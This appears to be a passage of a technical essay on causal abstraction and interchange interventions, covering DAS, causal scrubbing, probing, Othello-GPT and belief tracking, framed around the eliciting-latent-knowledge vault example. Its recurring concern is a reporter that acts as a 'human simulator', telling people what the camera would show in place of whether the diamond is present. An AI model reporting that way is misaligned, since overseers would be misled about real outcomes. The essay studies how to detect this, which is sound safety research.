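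Another remedy is to count only the pairs for which the swap should change the output. The vault has four such pairs, all with a clear camera in the base. Swapping the unused site gives the right output for none of them, and swapping the appearance variable gives it for three. This count shows that the unused site fails, but it discards useful evidence about the appearance variable, since three of the four bold cells are pairs for which the video should not change. It seems better to report both kinds of pair separately than to drop either.

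If nobody tampers with the camera in any input, only the four cells in the upper left of the table remain. The numbers in those cells always agree, so D and A both score 100%, and more inputs of this kind will never distinguish them. If tampering is rare, the pairs that distinguish them are rare too and hardly affect an average.

However, the test does not need an example of a hidden theft. The base can be a case where the diamond is safe behind a screen, and the source a theft in plain view. Copying D leaves the video showing a diamond, while copying A makes it show an empty pedestal. People can judge both situations correctly if they know the screen is there, for instance because they put it up. D and A have equal values on these inputs, so labels alone would not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, but the swap distinguishes the variables they report. This evidence is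 easy to miss, because the appearance variable fails on only one of the nine pairs formed from the rows of the toy model's truth table other than the hidden theft.

A perfect score on all 16 pairs also would not show that a site carries the diamond variable, D, rather than a record of the theft. In the toy model, the theft affects the video only through the diamond, so both kinds of site produce the same videos.

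### A language model that compares sentences

Geiger and colleagues ran the first large experiments with this test in 2021, after a smaller study the year before. They chose a task in which the right intermediate steps are known. A program generates pairs of English sentences from templates, and a network has to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm labels each pair by comparing the words in matching positions, combining the results into relations between phrases, and working up to the relation between the whole sentences.

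On the hardest version of the task, BERT, a 12-layer language model further trained on these sentences, labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of network that the researchers trained from scratch, got 46.3% right. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm.

The researchers tested 13 of the algorithm's intermediate relations one at a time, including the relation between the object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". For each relation, they considered dozens of places in BERT that might hold it. Each place was the set of activations in one layer at one word's position. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and, at each place, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. The algorithm gave the label that each swap should produce.

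They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked in both directions, rather than computing an average score. They also required at least one swap in the set to change the correct label, which rules out locations the network never uses. Within such a set, the abstraction holds exactly, at least for that one relation.

For the relation between object phrases, the best place was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. The largest set there had 383 examples. For the other 12 relations, the largest sets ranged from 55 to 214 examples. In the LSTM, no set had more than 25. So BERT seems to use parts of the algorithm on some inputs, while the LSTM shows little sign of doing so.

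The set of 383 contains only the examples on which the swaps happened to work, and it gives no rule for predicting which new sentences BERT will use the relation on. Geiger and colleagues also tried rival variables, computed from slightly more or fewer words than the four in the object phrases. All did worse, many by a wide margin. But a rival that also included the subject noun of the first sentence reached 372 examples, so the experiment barely favours the intended variable over this one.

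*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed using swaps for training as well as testing. A researcher inserts the source's activations into the base run and trains the network to give the answer that the high-level model gives after the same swap. The paper used the sentence task in the hope that BERT would solve it perfectly once it fully represented the phrase relation. This training aims to make a network fit a hypothesis rather than to discover how an existing network works.

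### Compared with probing

A more common way to look for a concept in a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

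Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe is misleading. The network's three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k from the inputs i, j and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of 0. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, which seems to support the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. An interchange intervention refutes this hypothesis. If we copy the first unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the output should be 12 under the hypothesis, but it is still 6.

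In BERT, too, probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place the researchers examined, but swaps succeeded at only a few of those places. The probe results held after the researchers subtracted each probe's accuracy on a task with random labels, to correct for what a probe could learn by itself.

In the vault example, a probe for the diamond could succeed by reading a record that has no influence on the predicted video. If its training examples included no hidden thefts, it could also succeed by reading the appearance variable. The swap test can rule out unused records, as well as the appearance variable if some of the inputs involve a screen.

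### Compared with activation patching

Activation patching means replacing some of a network's activations during a run and seeing what happens to its output. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". We store its activations, run it on the same prompt about Germany, and replace one component's activations with the stored ones. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component's activations carry information that affects the answer.

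Activation patching is mechanically the same operation as an interchange intervention, and some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Others also count setting activations to zero or adding noise to them as patching. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" for the broad family and "interchange intervention" for copying the values that variables have on another input, which researchers can do in both the high-level model and the network.

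The high-level model predicts the result of each swap. Without that prediction, a researcher can only test whether a patch moves the output towards the source run's output. Suppose we patch from a run with a theft in plain view into a run in which the diamond is safe and the camera clear. The diamond disappears from the video whether the patched site represents the theft, the diamond's presence or its appearance on camera. The patch therefore shows only that the site lies on a route from the theft to the video. To tell whether the site represents the diamond's presence or its appearance, we need pairs of inputs for which the two possibilities predict different outputs, and we need the toy model to find those pairs.

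### Compared with causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests a hypothesis by copying activations between inputs, but it makes only the replacements that shouldn't hurt performance if the hypothesis is true. If a site is supposed to carry D, we may replace its activations with those from any other input with the same value of D. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis may come from a random input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as it can at once. The researcher then checks how much of the network's original performance remains.

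The high-level model is used here only to determine which inputs are interchangeable, and nobody intervenes on it. In the vault example, if we again leave out the hidden theft, D and A are equal on every remaining input. Inputs with the same D then have the same A, so every replacement that the hypothesis permits leaves the video unchanged, even if the site carries A. Redwood Research acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the data. An interchange intervention can do so here, because it can copy the site's state from a run where the diamond is missing into a run where it is present.

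Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, since it tests all parts of an explanation together. Redwood Research applied it to a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They measured how much of the network's performance each explanation recovered, where 100% is its normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two versions that left some steps unspecified recovered 88% and 84%, while the full explanation recovered 72%. They also tested an account of how a two-layer language model continues patterns from earlier in a text. The simple account recovered 35%, and a much revised one recovered 86%.

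Redwood Research hoped explanations of this sort might eventually help with ELK, perhaps without any person understanding them. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy scale. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under similar tests. Finding one variable in a predictor is a smaller task than explaining everything it does, but the negative results are a reason to expect imperfect matches there too.

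## Searching for the part of a network that carries a variable

The swap test has to be run on a specific site, and nobody knows where in the vault's predictor to look. One could try every neuron, then every pair, and so on, and keep the group with the highest IIA. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers tried only some of them. Even an exhaustive search fails if each neuron mixes the variable with something else.

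### A predictor with two neurons

Suppose one layer of the predictor has only two neurons, which store the theft T and the covered camera C as

h1 = (T + C)/√2
h2 = (T − C)/√2

Later layers recover T as (h1 + h2)/√2 and C as (h1 − h2)/√2, then compute the video, V = max(1 − T, C). The predictor is always right, and the layer also holds D, since D = 1 − T.

If the source is a theft in plain view, (T, C) = (1, 0), and the base is a safe diamond with a clear camera, (0, 0), the neurons hold 0.707 and 0.707 on the source and 0 and 0 on the base. Copying only h1 from the source into the base gives 0.707 and 0, which later layers decode as T = 0.5 and C = 0.5. A value of 0.5 has no meaning for either variable in the toy vault model, and no input produces this state.

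Copying h1 or h2 fails differently for other pairs. For example, if the base is a safe diamond behind a screen, (0, 1), h1 is 0.707 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Copying h2 changes both T and C, which turns the base into the source.

We can instead copy along the direction (0.707, 0.707), in which the activations move when T changes. For the base (0, 1), the source's activations differ from the base's by (0, 1.414), a distance of 1 along this direction. Adding that step to the base's activations gives (1.414, 0), which later layers decode as T = 1 and C = 1. The swap copies the theft but leaves the screen in place, so the video still shows a diamond, as the toy model predicts.

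The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store concepts as directions like this one. A variable may need several directions, which together span a subspace, such as a two-dimensional one for months arranged in a circle. The hypothesis is true of our predictor because we built it that way, but it is an assumption about a trained network.

### Distributed alignment search

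We could find the right direction by hand because we had the equations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns the direction from swaps.

1. Write down a high-level model and pick a variable. Choose a layer of the network and a subspace size, k.
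2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. Make each swap in the high-level model and record the output as the label.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. For each pair, swap k of the rotated coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compute the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled output.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the cross-entropy, and repeat. The network's own weights stay fixed.
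6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the two-neuron predictor, the rotation has one adjustable number, the angle of the direction. An angle of 0° means copying h1 alone, and 45° is the direction for T. Suppose the predictor assigns probability max(1 − T, C) to a video with a diamond. For the source (1, 0) and the base (0, 0), the label is an empty pedestal.

| Angle | T after swap | C after swap | Probability of a diamond | Cross-entropy |
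|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20° | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20°, the empty pedestal is already the more likely video, so IIA counts the swap as a success and turning the direction further does not raise it. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the direction reaches 45°, so the search minimises cross-entropy instead of maximising IIA. A search over single neurons could test only 0° and 90°.

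The subspace size also matters. With k = 2, the swap copies T and C together and reproduces the source's video, just as copying A would, so the layer scores 100% as a site for A even though it stores only T and C. With k = 1, no direction passes as A, because making the video show a theft in plain view would require the swap to raise T when the base is a safe diamond in clear view, but lower C when the base is a theft behind a screen.

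Researchers often choose k by trial. For example, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained separate rotations for different values of k and kept the best. The researcher must supply everything else in the first two steps, including the hypothesis and the correct label for every swap. DAS also assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace at the chosen place.

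### Relations and records of words

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on comparing two pairs of objects, using trained networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first pair matched and another for whether the second pair did. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and assigning whole neurons to match the learned rotation as closely as possible reached 0.73. For the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, IIA never rose above 0.55, compared with about 0.50 expected from guessing.

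These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. They show how well a rotation could fit each hypothesis, but not how well it would do on new pairs. Comparing the hypotheses is still informative because all of them had the same advantage.

The subspace that DAS found for "the first pair matches" might have held separate records of the two objects, which later layers then compared. To check, the researchers trained a second rotation inside that subspace to look for the first object alone. This rotation scored 0.51, so the network seems to store the relation itself.

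The same check gave a different result for BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, as "in a taxi" entails "in a car". The high-level model had one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, but a second rotation split the entailment variable into records of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT's layer passed as a site for the relation much as our two-neuron layer passed as a site for A.

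Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the pair task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when a layer had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a wide layer contains many accidental directions to choose from. A high IIA on training pairs is therefore weaker evidence that a layer carries the variable when the layer is wide.

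### Scaling up to Alpaca

A layer with 1,024 activations allows 1,024 subspace sizes, and plain DAS needs a separate search for each. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids these separate searches by learning the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to mix in. A movable boundary separates weights near 1 from weights near 0. The transition between them sharpens during training until the method either swaps a coordinate completely or leaves it unchanged.

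Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was large for this kind of work in 2023. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca got 85% of the cases right. They compared four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| What the high-level model stores | Best IIA | IIA with random rotation |
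|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base has bounds of $3 and $7 and a price of $2, so the answer is no. If we copy "above the lower bound" from a source where it is true, the answer should become yes, because $2 is still below the upper bound. Alpaca usually behaved this way. The first IIA is higher than Alpaca's ordinary accuracy, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to swaps sometimes putting the network in a better state than its own computation did.

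The rotation also worked on inputs unlike those in training. Trained with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, it had an IIA of 0.95 with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the prompt, and also when the answers were "True" and "False". For a network of the same design with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 0.69 on the task it was trained on, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0 on every transfer test. Transfer is therefore much better evidence than the original score that a network carries the variable.

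With Boundless DAS, the researcher doesn't have to choose k, but every other assumption remains. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is absent. The network might store the variable non-linearly, or use an algorithm the researcher didn't test.

### Choosing the place automatically

A language model has a separate set of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Researchers usually guess which token holds a concept, often the last token of a name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a second network, called a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork takes a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the model's activations for the base and source prompts. It then picks the tokens to swap between and constructs a subspace for the concept.

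They tested it on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other things. For example, the base might be a question about Albert Einstein's field of study, and the source might mention Marie Curie. Copying the field of study should change the answer from physics to chemistry, but copying the birth year should leave it as physics. RAVEL scores these two kinds of swap separately and averages the scores, so a method can't do well by copying everything or by changing nothing. In the vault, copying the diamond's presence should likewise change D and leave C alone.

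HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100 on the language model Llama3-8B. A version of DAS that trains on both kinds of swap but uses the last token of each name scored 76.0.

Much of that gain came from letting HyperDAS read a value from one token in the source and write it to a different token in the base, which is hard to justify. For city names with three tokens, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last. If it had found where the model stores the attribute, it should be able to read and write in the same place. A variant that encouraged reading and writing in the same place scored 76.9, hardly better than the older method.

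Sun and colleagues knew that a powerful search might steer the model instead of discovering what it represents. The hypernetwork could, for instance, have learned to check which attribute the base prompt is about and make an effective swap only when the answer should change. To prevent this, they hid that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. HyperDAS still depends on correct labels for the swaps, a choice of layer, and linear subspaces. A description like "whether the diamond is present" would therefore not be enough to locate that variable, because the hypernetwork learns what the description refers to from the labelled swaps.

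### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, partly because researchers had been judging each new method by a different measure. They found that DAS located variables better than the other methods they tried. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did no better than ordinary neurons.

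The competition in late 2025 added two entries, both from one team. The scores below, from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B at each method's best layer. The first three columns are city attributes from RAVEL, and the last is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
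| Copy the whole activation vector | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 |
| Select sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 |
| Select neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 | – |
| DAS with a small network added in training | 89 | 78 | 79 | 94 |

The first row is a useful baseline. The table omits the letter of the answer. Copying the whole vector scores 100% on that variable at the best layer, so it hardly tests whether a method can separate one variable from another. Position is a better test, and DAS beats copying the whole vector on it by 23 points.

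The two new entries did best, but the organisers want more evidence that they found variables the model uses, because a flexible enough map can learn to compute a variable itself. Even these entries fail on about a fifth of the swaps for a city's country, and DAS reaches only 65% for the carried digit in addition. These are simple variables whose values the researchers know in advance. A predictor's variable for a diamond would probably be harder to isolate, and people would have fewer reliable labels to work with.

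### How Llama adds months

DAS can also find a subspace that passes the test even though the variable it carries has been slightly mislabeled. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so a natural guess is that it moves six steps around the circle from August.

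The first causal model had variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs of prompts that Llama answered correctly, trained on 3,584 of them and tested on the other 512. They tried every layer and subspaces of up to 8 dimensions, and the largest subspaces usually did best.

The variables were in layer 18. Just before the layer's feed-forward block, IIA was 93% for the starting month and 98% for the number to add. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the resulting month could now be swapped with an IIA of 85%. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays and hours gave similar results.

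But these scores don't show how the block combines them. Llama might move around the circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and convert 14 to February later. To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into ordinary sums. When the activations came from "six months after August", Llama tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Questions whose answer is March gave different outputs depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15, so the subspace held the sum. DAS had found this subspace when searching for the resulting month because later layers turn the sum into a month.

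Twenty-eight neurons in the block perform much of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

Even for month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the right sum in 63% of cases. This is a modest real example of a network computing something that its output doesn't reflect, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* supposes the vault's predictor might.

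Feucht and colleagues could correct the name because they had a second hypothesis and knew the right answer for every swap. In the vault, a subspace that passed as "diamond present" might hold the diamond's coordinates. This would be harmless, since a reporter could work out from the coordinates whether the diamond is there. It would be worse if the subspace held something that matched the diamond's presence only on the tested pairs.

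### Searching without a hypothesis

All these methods start with a variable that somebody has named. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements alone. They assume the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. In a neural network, many neurons might influence a factor for "even number", which would influence many later neurons.

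Let A be a table in which A_ij = 1 if neuron i influences neuron j. Under this assumption, A splits into two smaller tables, Q and R, where Q_ik = 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and R_jk = 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. Then A_ij = 1 exactly when Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for some factor k.

Several pairs of smaller tables could produce the same A. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from that factor. An anchor's row or column in A copies its factor's pattern of connections. Under this assumption, they prove that the split is unique, apart from the order of the factors, and that a model built from the true factors is an abstraction of the detailed one. The factors' values can still be relabelled, so a factor for the diamond could use either 0 or 1 for "present". The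 method also requires the number of factors in advance.

In artificial systems built to satisfy these assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the mechanisms into or out of the factors were linear. When all the mechanisms were non-linear, the correlation was 0.63. The theory predicts a drop in this case because relabelling can stretch a factor's scale unevenly.

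Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. From 96 activations per network, their method learned three factors, which they compared with divisibility by 2, 3 and 6. The match averaged 0.72 on a measure of dependence from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. One factor closely tracked whether the number was even, but the match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker. The networks might use some other method for that part, or the search might have missed it. Saulus and colleagues did not test whether changing a factor changes a network's output as predicted, which they leave to future work.

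If this method worked on the vault's predictor, it would return a list of numbered factors, and someone would still have to identify which one represents the diamond. Matching factors to people's labels couldn't distinguish the diamond's presence from its appearance, so they would have to choose by the factors' causal roles.

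## Causes inside the computation and causes in the world it models

Two causal models are relevant to a predictor. One describes the world, where thieves remove diamonds and cameras film what is in front of them. The other describes the predictor's computation, where earlier activations determine later ones. Swapping activations intervenes on the computation, but people know the diamond's causal role from the world.

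The two models have the same arrows if the predictor simulates events forward in time. It might compute from the proposed actions whether a thief will get in, then whether the diamond will still be there, then how the scene will look. In that case, the toy vault model describes both processes, and quantities t, c, d and a in the predictor correspond to T, C, D and A in the world.

But predictors also have to reason from evidence. Christiano and colleagues describe one that starts from the actions and the first part of the video. This footage comes first in the computation, even though it is an effect of whatever happened in front of the camera.

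### A footprint on the floor

Suppose the camera films the vault's floor and then turns to the pedestal. Let F be 1 if the first part of the video shows a footprint and 0 otherwise. A thief who came before the recording always leaves a footprint and nobody else does, so in the world F = T. As before, D = 1 − T, and the second part of the video is V = max(D, C). The predictor can't observe T. It reads F and computes t = F, d = 1 − t and V = max(d, c).

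The two models give the same results on every ordinary run but different results under interventions. The table starts from a run with no thief and a clear camera.

| Change | Footprint | Theft | Diamond | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World: a thief takes the diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor: we set t to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World: someone paints a footprint on the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
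| Predictor: we change F to 1 in its input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A real theft would have left a footprint, but the predictor computes its theft variable t from the footprint input F. Setting t to 1, whether directly or with a swap, therefore changes only what the predictor computes from t and leaves F at 0. Changing F to 1 makes the predictor forecast an empty pedestal, even though painting a footprint on the floor would not cause a theft.

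A test that compares only V would miss the difference between the second and third rows. But suppose the camera returns to the floor at the end, and the predictor forecasts this last shot by copying F. After we set t to 1, the forecast shows an empty pedestal and a clean floor. In the world model, a theft comes with a footprint, so a test based on that model would count this forecast as a failure, even though we changed the right activation.

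The predictor can also reverse the world's causal order, in which theft removes the diamond. Suppose the first part of the video shows the pedestal, and the predictor infers a theft if the pedestal is empty. It computes d (whether the diamond is present) from the video, then computes t (whether there was a theft) as 1 − d. The equation d = 1 − t still holds on ordinary runs, but setting t no longer affects d, while setting d changes t. A search for "the variable that theft switches off" would therefore reject d, even though d represents the diamond.

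Evidence is also rarely conclusive. Suppose 10% of recordings follow a theft, thieves leave a footprint 90% of the time, and guards leave one before 10% of the other recordings. Then

P(T = 1 given F = 1) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Without a footprint, the probability is about 0.012. So t is either 0.5 or 0.012, whereas the variables in the world model, including T, can only be 0 or 1. A model of the computation therefore needs variables for probabilities.

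### Which model the test should use

The high-level model in a swap test should therefore be a model of the inference. Its inputs are the actions and the first part of the video, its intermediate variables are estimates, and its output is the forecast. We still need the world model to determine what each variable estimates and, in cases that people understand, what its correct value is.

People know the causal order of thefts and footprints much better than the order in which a predictor makes its inferences. They could write several models of the inference and compare their scores, as Wu and colleagues did with four algorithms for Alpaca's price task. It would also help to focus on the parts of the diamond's role that are probably the same in the model of the world and the model of the inference. In both, the actions come before the diamond's later whereabouts, and the diamond and the screen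 come before the second part of the video. Even this could fail if the predictor forecasts some videos by a shortcut that bypasses the diamond.

### When an activation represents the diamond

A model of the inference can show that d is a step in a computation, but we also want to know whether d is about the diamond. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. Geiger and colleagues apply these conditions to the variables that causal abstraction identifies.

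1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property.

Harding proposes an experiment for each. To test for information, we train a probe on the activations and check that it predicts the property on new inputs. The mutual information between a property Z and activations h is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a sufficiently accurate probe shows that h contains information about Z. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that the model may still not use this information, for instance because it is left over from earlier processing.

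To test whether a model uses a property, we change its activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay the same. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If making the information about singular and plural less certain makes the two words equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the output may be worse, but this is no evidence that the model was using information about singular and plural.

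To test whether a system's activations misrepresent a property, we take cases the system gets wrong and change the activations so that probes decode the property's true value. If the activations were misrepresenting the property, the output should improve.

We can run all three tests on d. First, a probe should predict from d whether the diamond is present in new cases. Second, setting d to 0.5 should make the forecast equally uncertain when the camera is clear and leave it unchanged when a screen covers the camera. If the site held the appearance, a, instead, setting it to 0.5 would make the forecast uncertain in both cases. Third, suppose a guard left the footprint. The diamond is safe, but the predictor computes d = 0 and forecasts an empty pedestal. Setting d to 1 should correct the forecast.

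The third test also shows why a doesn't represent the diamond. In a theft behind a screen, a = 1 although the diamond is gone. Changing a to 0 makes the forecast worse, because the real camera will show a diamond. If a represented the diamond, a = 1 would be a mistake, and changing it to 0 should improve the forecast.

The same case shows a weakness of the test. When a screen blocks the camera, the forecast is right whatever the value of d, so the predictor could be wrong about the diamond and still forecast accurately. We can use cases where the camera's view is clear to establish that d represents the diamond, but this doesn't guarantee that d is correct when a theft is hidden.

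Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The condition seems useful for the vault because applying it requires comparing the predictor with the diamond itself. Harding notes that a theory of meaning based on causal roles needs something extra to cover properties of the outside world, such as roles that extend beyond the system. The diamond's later presence is correlated with d because earlier events, such as the theft, affect both. It can't cause d, since the predictor computes d before the events it forecasts.

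Harding also allows that two properties may be so closely correlated that nobody can change the information about one without changing the other. It may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The diamond's presence and its appearance could be such a pair if no recording involves tampering.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiments on how models represent states of the world used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, without the rules or any depiction of the board.

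After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it with one of the four possible opening moves excluded, leaving out every game that began with that move. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't just have memorised games.

Non-linear probes predicted from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with 26.2% in the same layer of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction changed for one square. Unlike in a swap, the probe therefore defined what the intervention meant. If the changed board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted how many were illegal and how many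 legal moves were missing.

In 1,000 positions where a legal game could reach the changed board, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The list of moves in the input still implies the old board, but the network's predictions follow the new one.

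Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe worked if it classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. It was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for a linear probe for colour. A black disc belongs to the current player on odd-numbered moves and to the opponent on even-numbered ones, so colour is not a linear function of what the network stores. Adding one of the probe's directions to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Removing a disc in the same way gave 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

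The network's computation only partly follows the order of the game. In the game, each board results from the previous board and the latest move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board one move at a time, because that would take about 60 layers and the network has only eight.

In the game, the board also determines which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where they could read off the whole board with the first where they could read off all the legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves could sometimes be read off at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But when they changed the network's representation of the board in 1,000 endgame positions, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average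 of only 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have several ways to find legal moves, including one that uses the board. A predictor might likewise forecast most videos by a shortcut and still keep track of the diamond, so a low score for d on some inputs would not show that the predictor has no such variable.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used about 133,000 championship games and 24 million synthetic ones, and also concluded that language models can learn the game's rules instead of memorising patterns. It describes an ideal world model as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure, which is close to what the abstraction condition requires.

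### Facts and beliefs in a language model

A predictor has to track facts and beliefs separately to distinguish whether the diamond is present from what a viewer will believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses causal abstraction to study how language models do this in short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob can't see what Carla does and the model is asked what he believes her container holds, the right answer is "unknown".

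Prakash and colleagues hypothesize that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, then uses that label to fetch the word. They call each of these steps a lookback.

The researchers tested the last step in Llama-3-70B. The question in the base story is about Carla's own container, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source story, Carla comes first and pours tea. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the source run into the base run. If these activations carry the word, the answer should become "tea". If they carry the label "first", it should become "beer", the first drink in the base story. With activations copied after layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and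 52, it was consistently "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. This is strong evidence that the activations at those layers carry the label.

In other stories, a sentence says whether one character can observe the other. The researchers copied activations from a story where the character can observe the other into one where the character can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations for this sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying both together worked. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model stores a label with the sentence and a matching label with the later tokens, and can't retrieve the information if only one of them changes.

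These stories resemble the vault, where the diamond and the screen together determine what a viewer believes. Llama seems to store what happened separately from who could see it, and to combine the two when a question requires both. This is encouraging for building a direct translator, which only works if the facts are available separately from anyone's beliefs.

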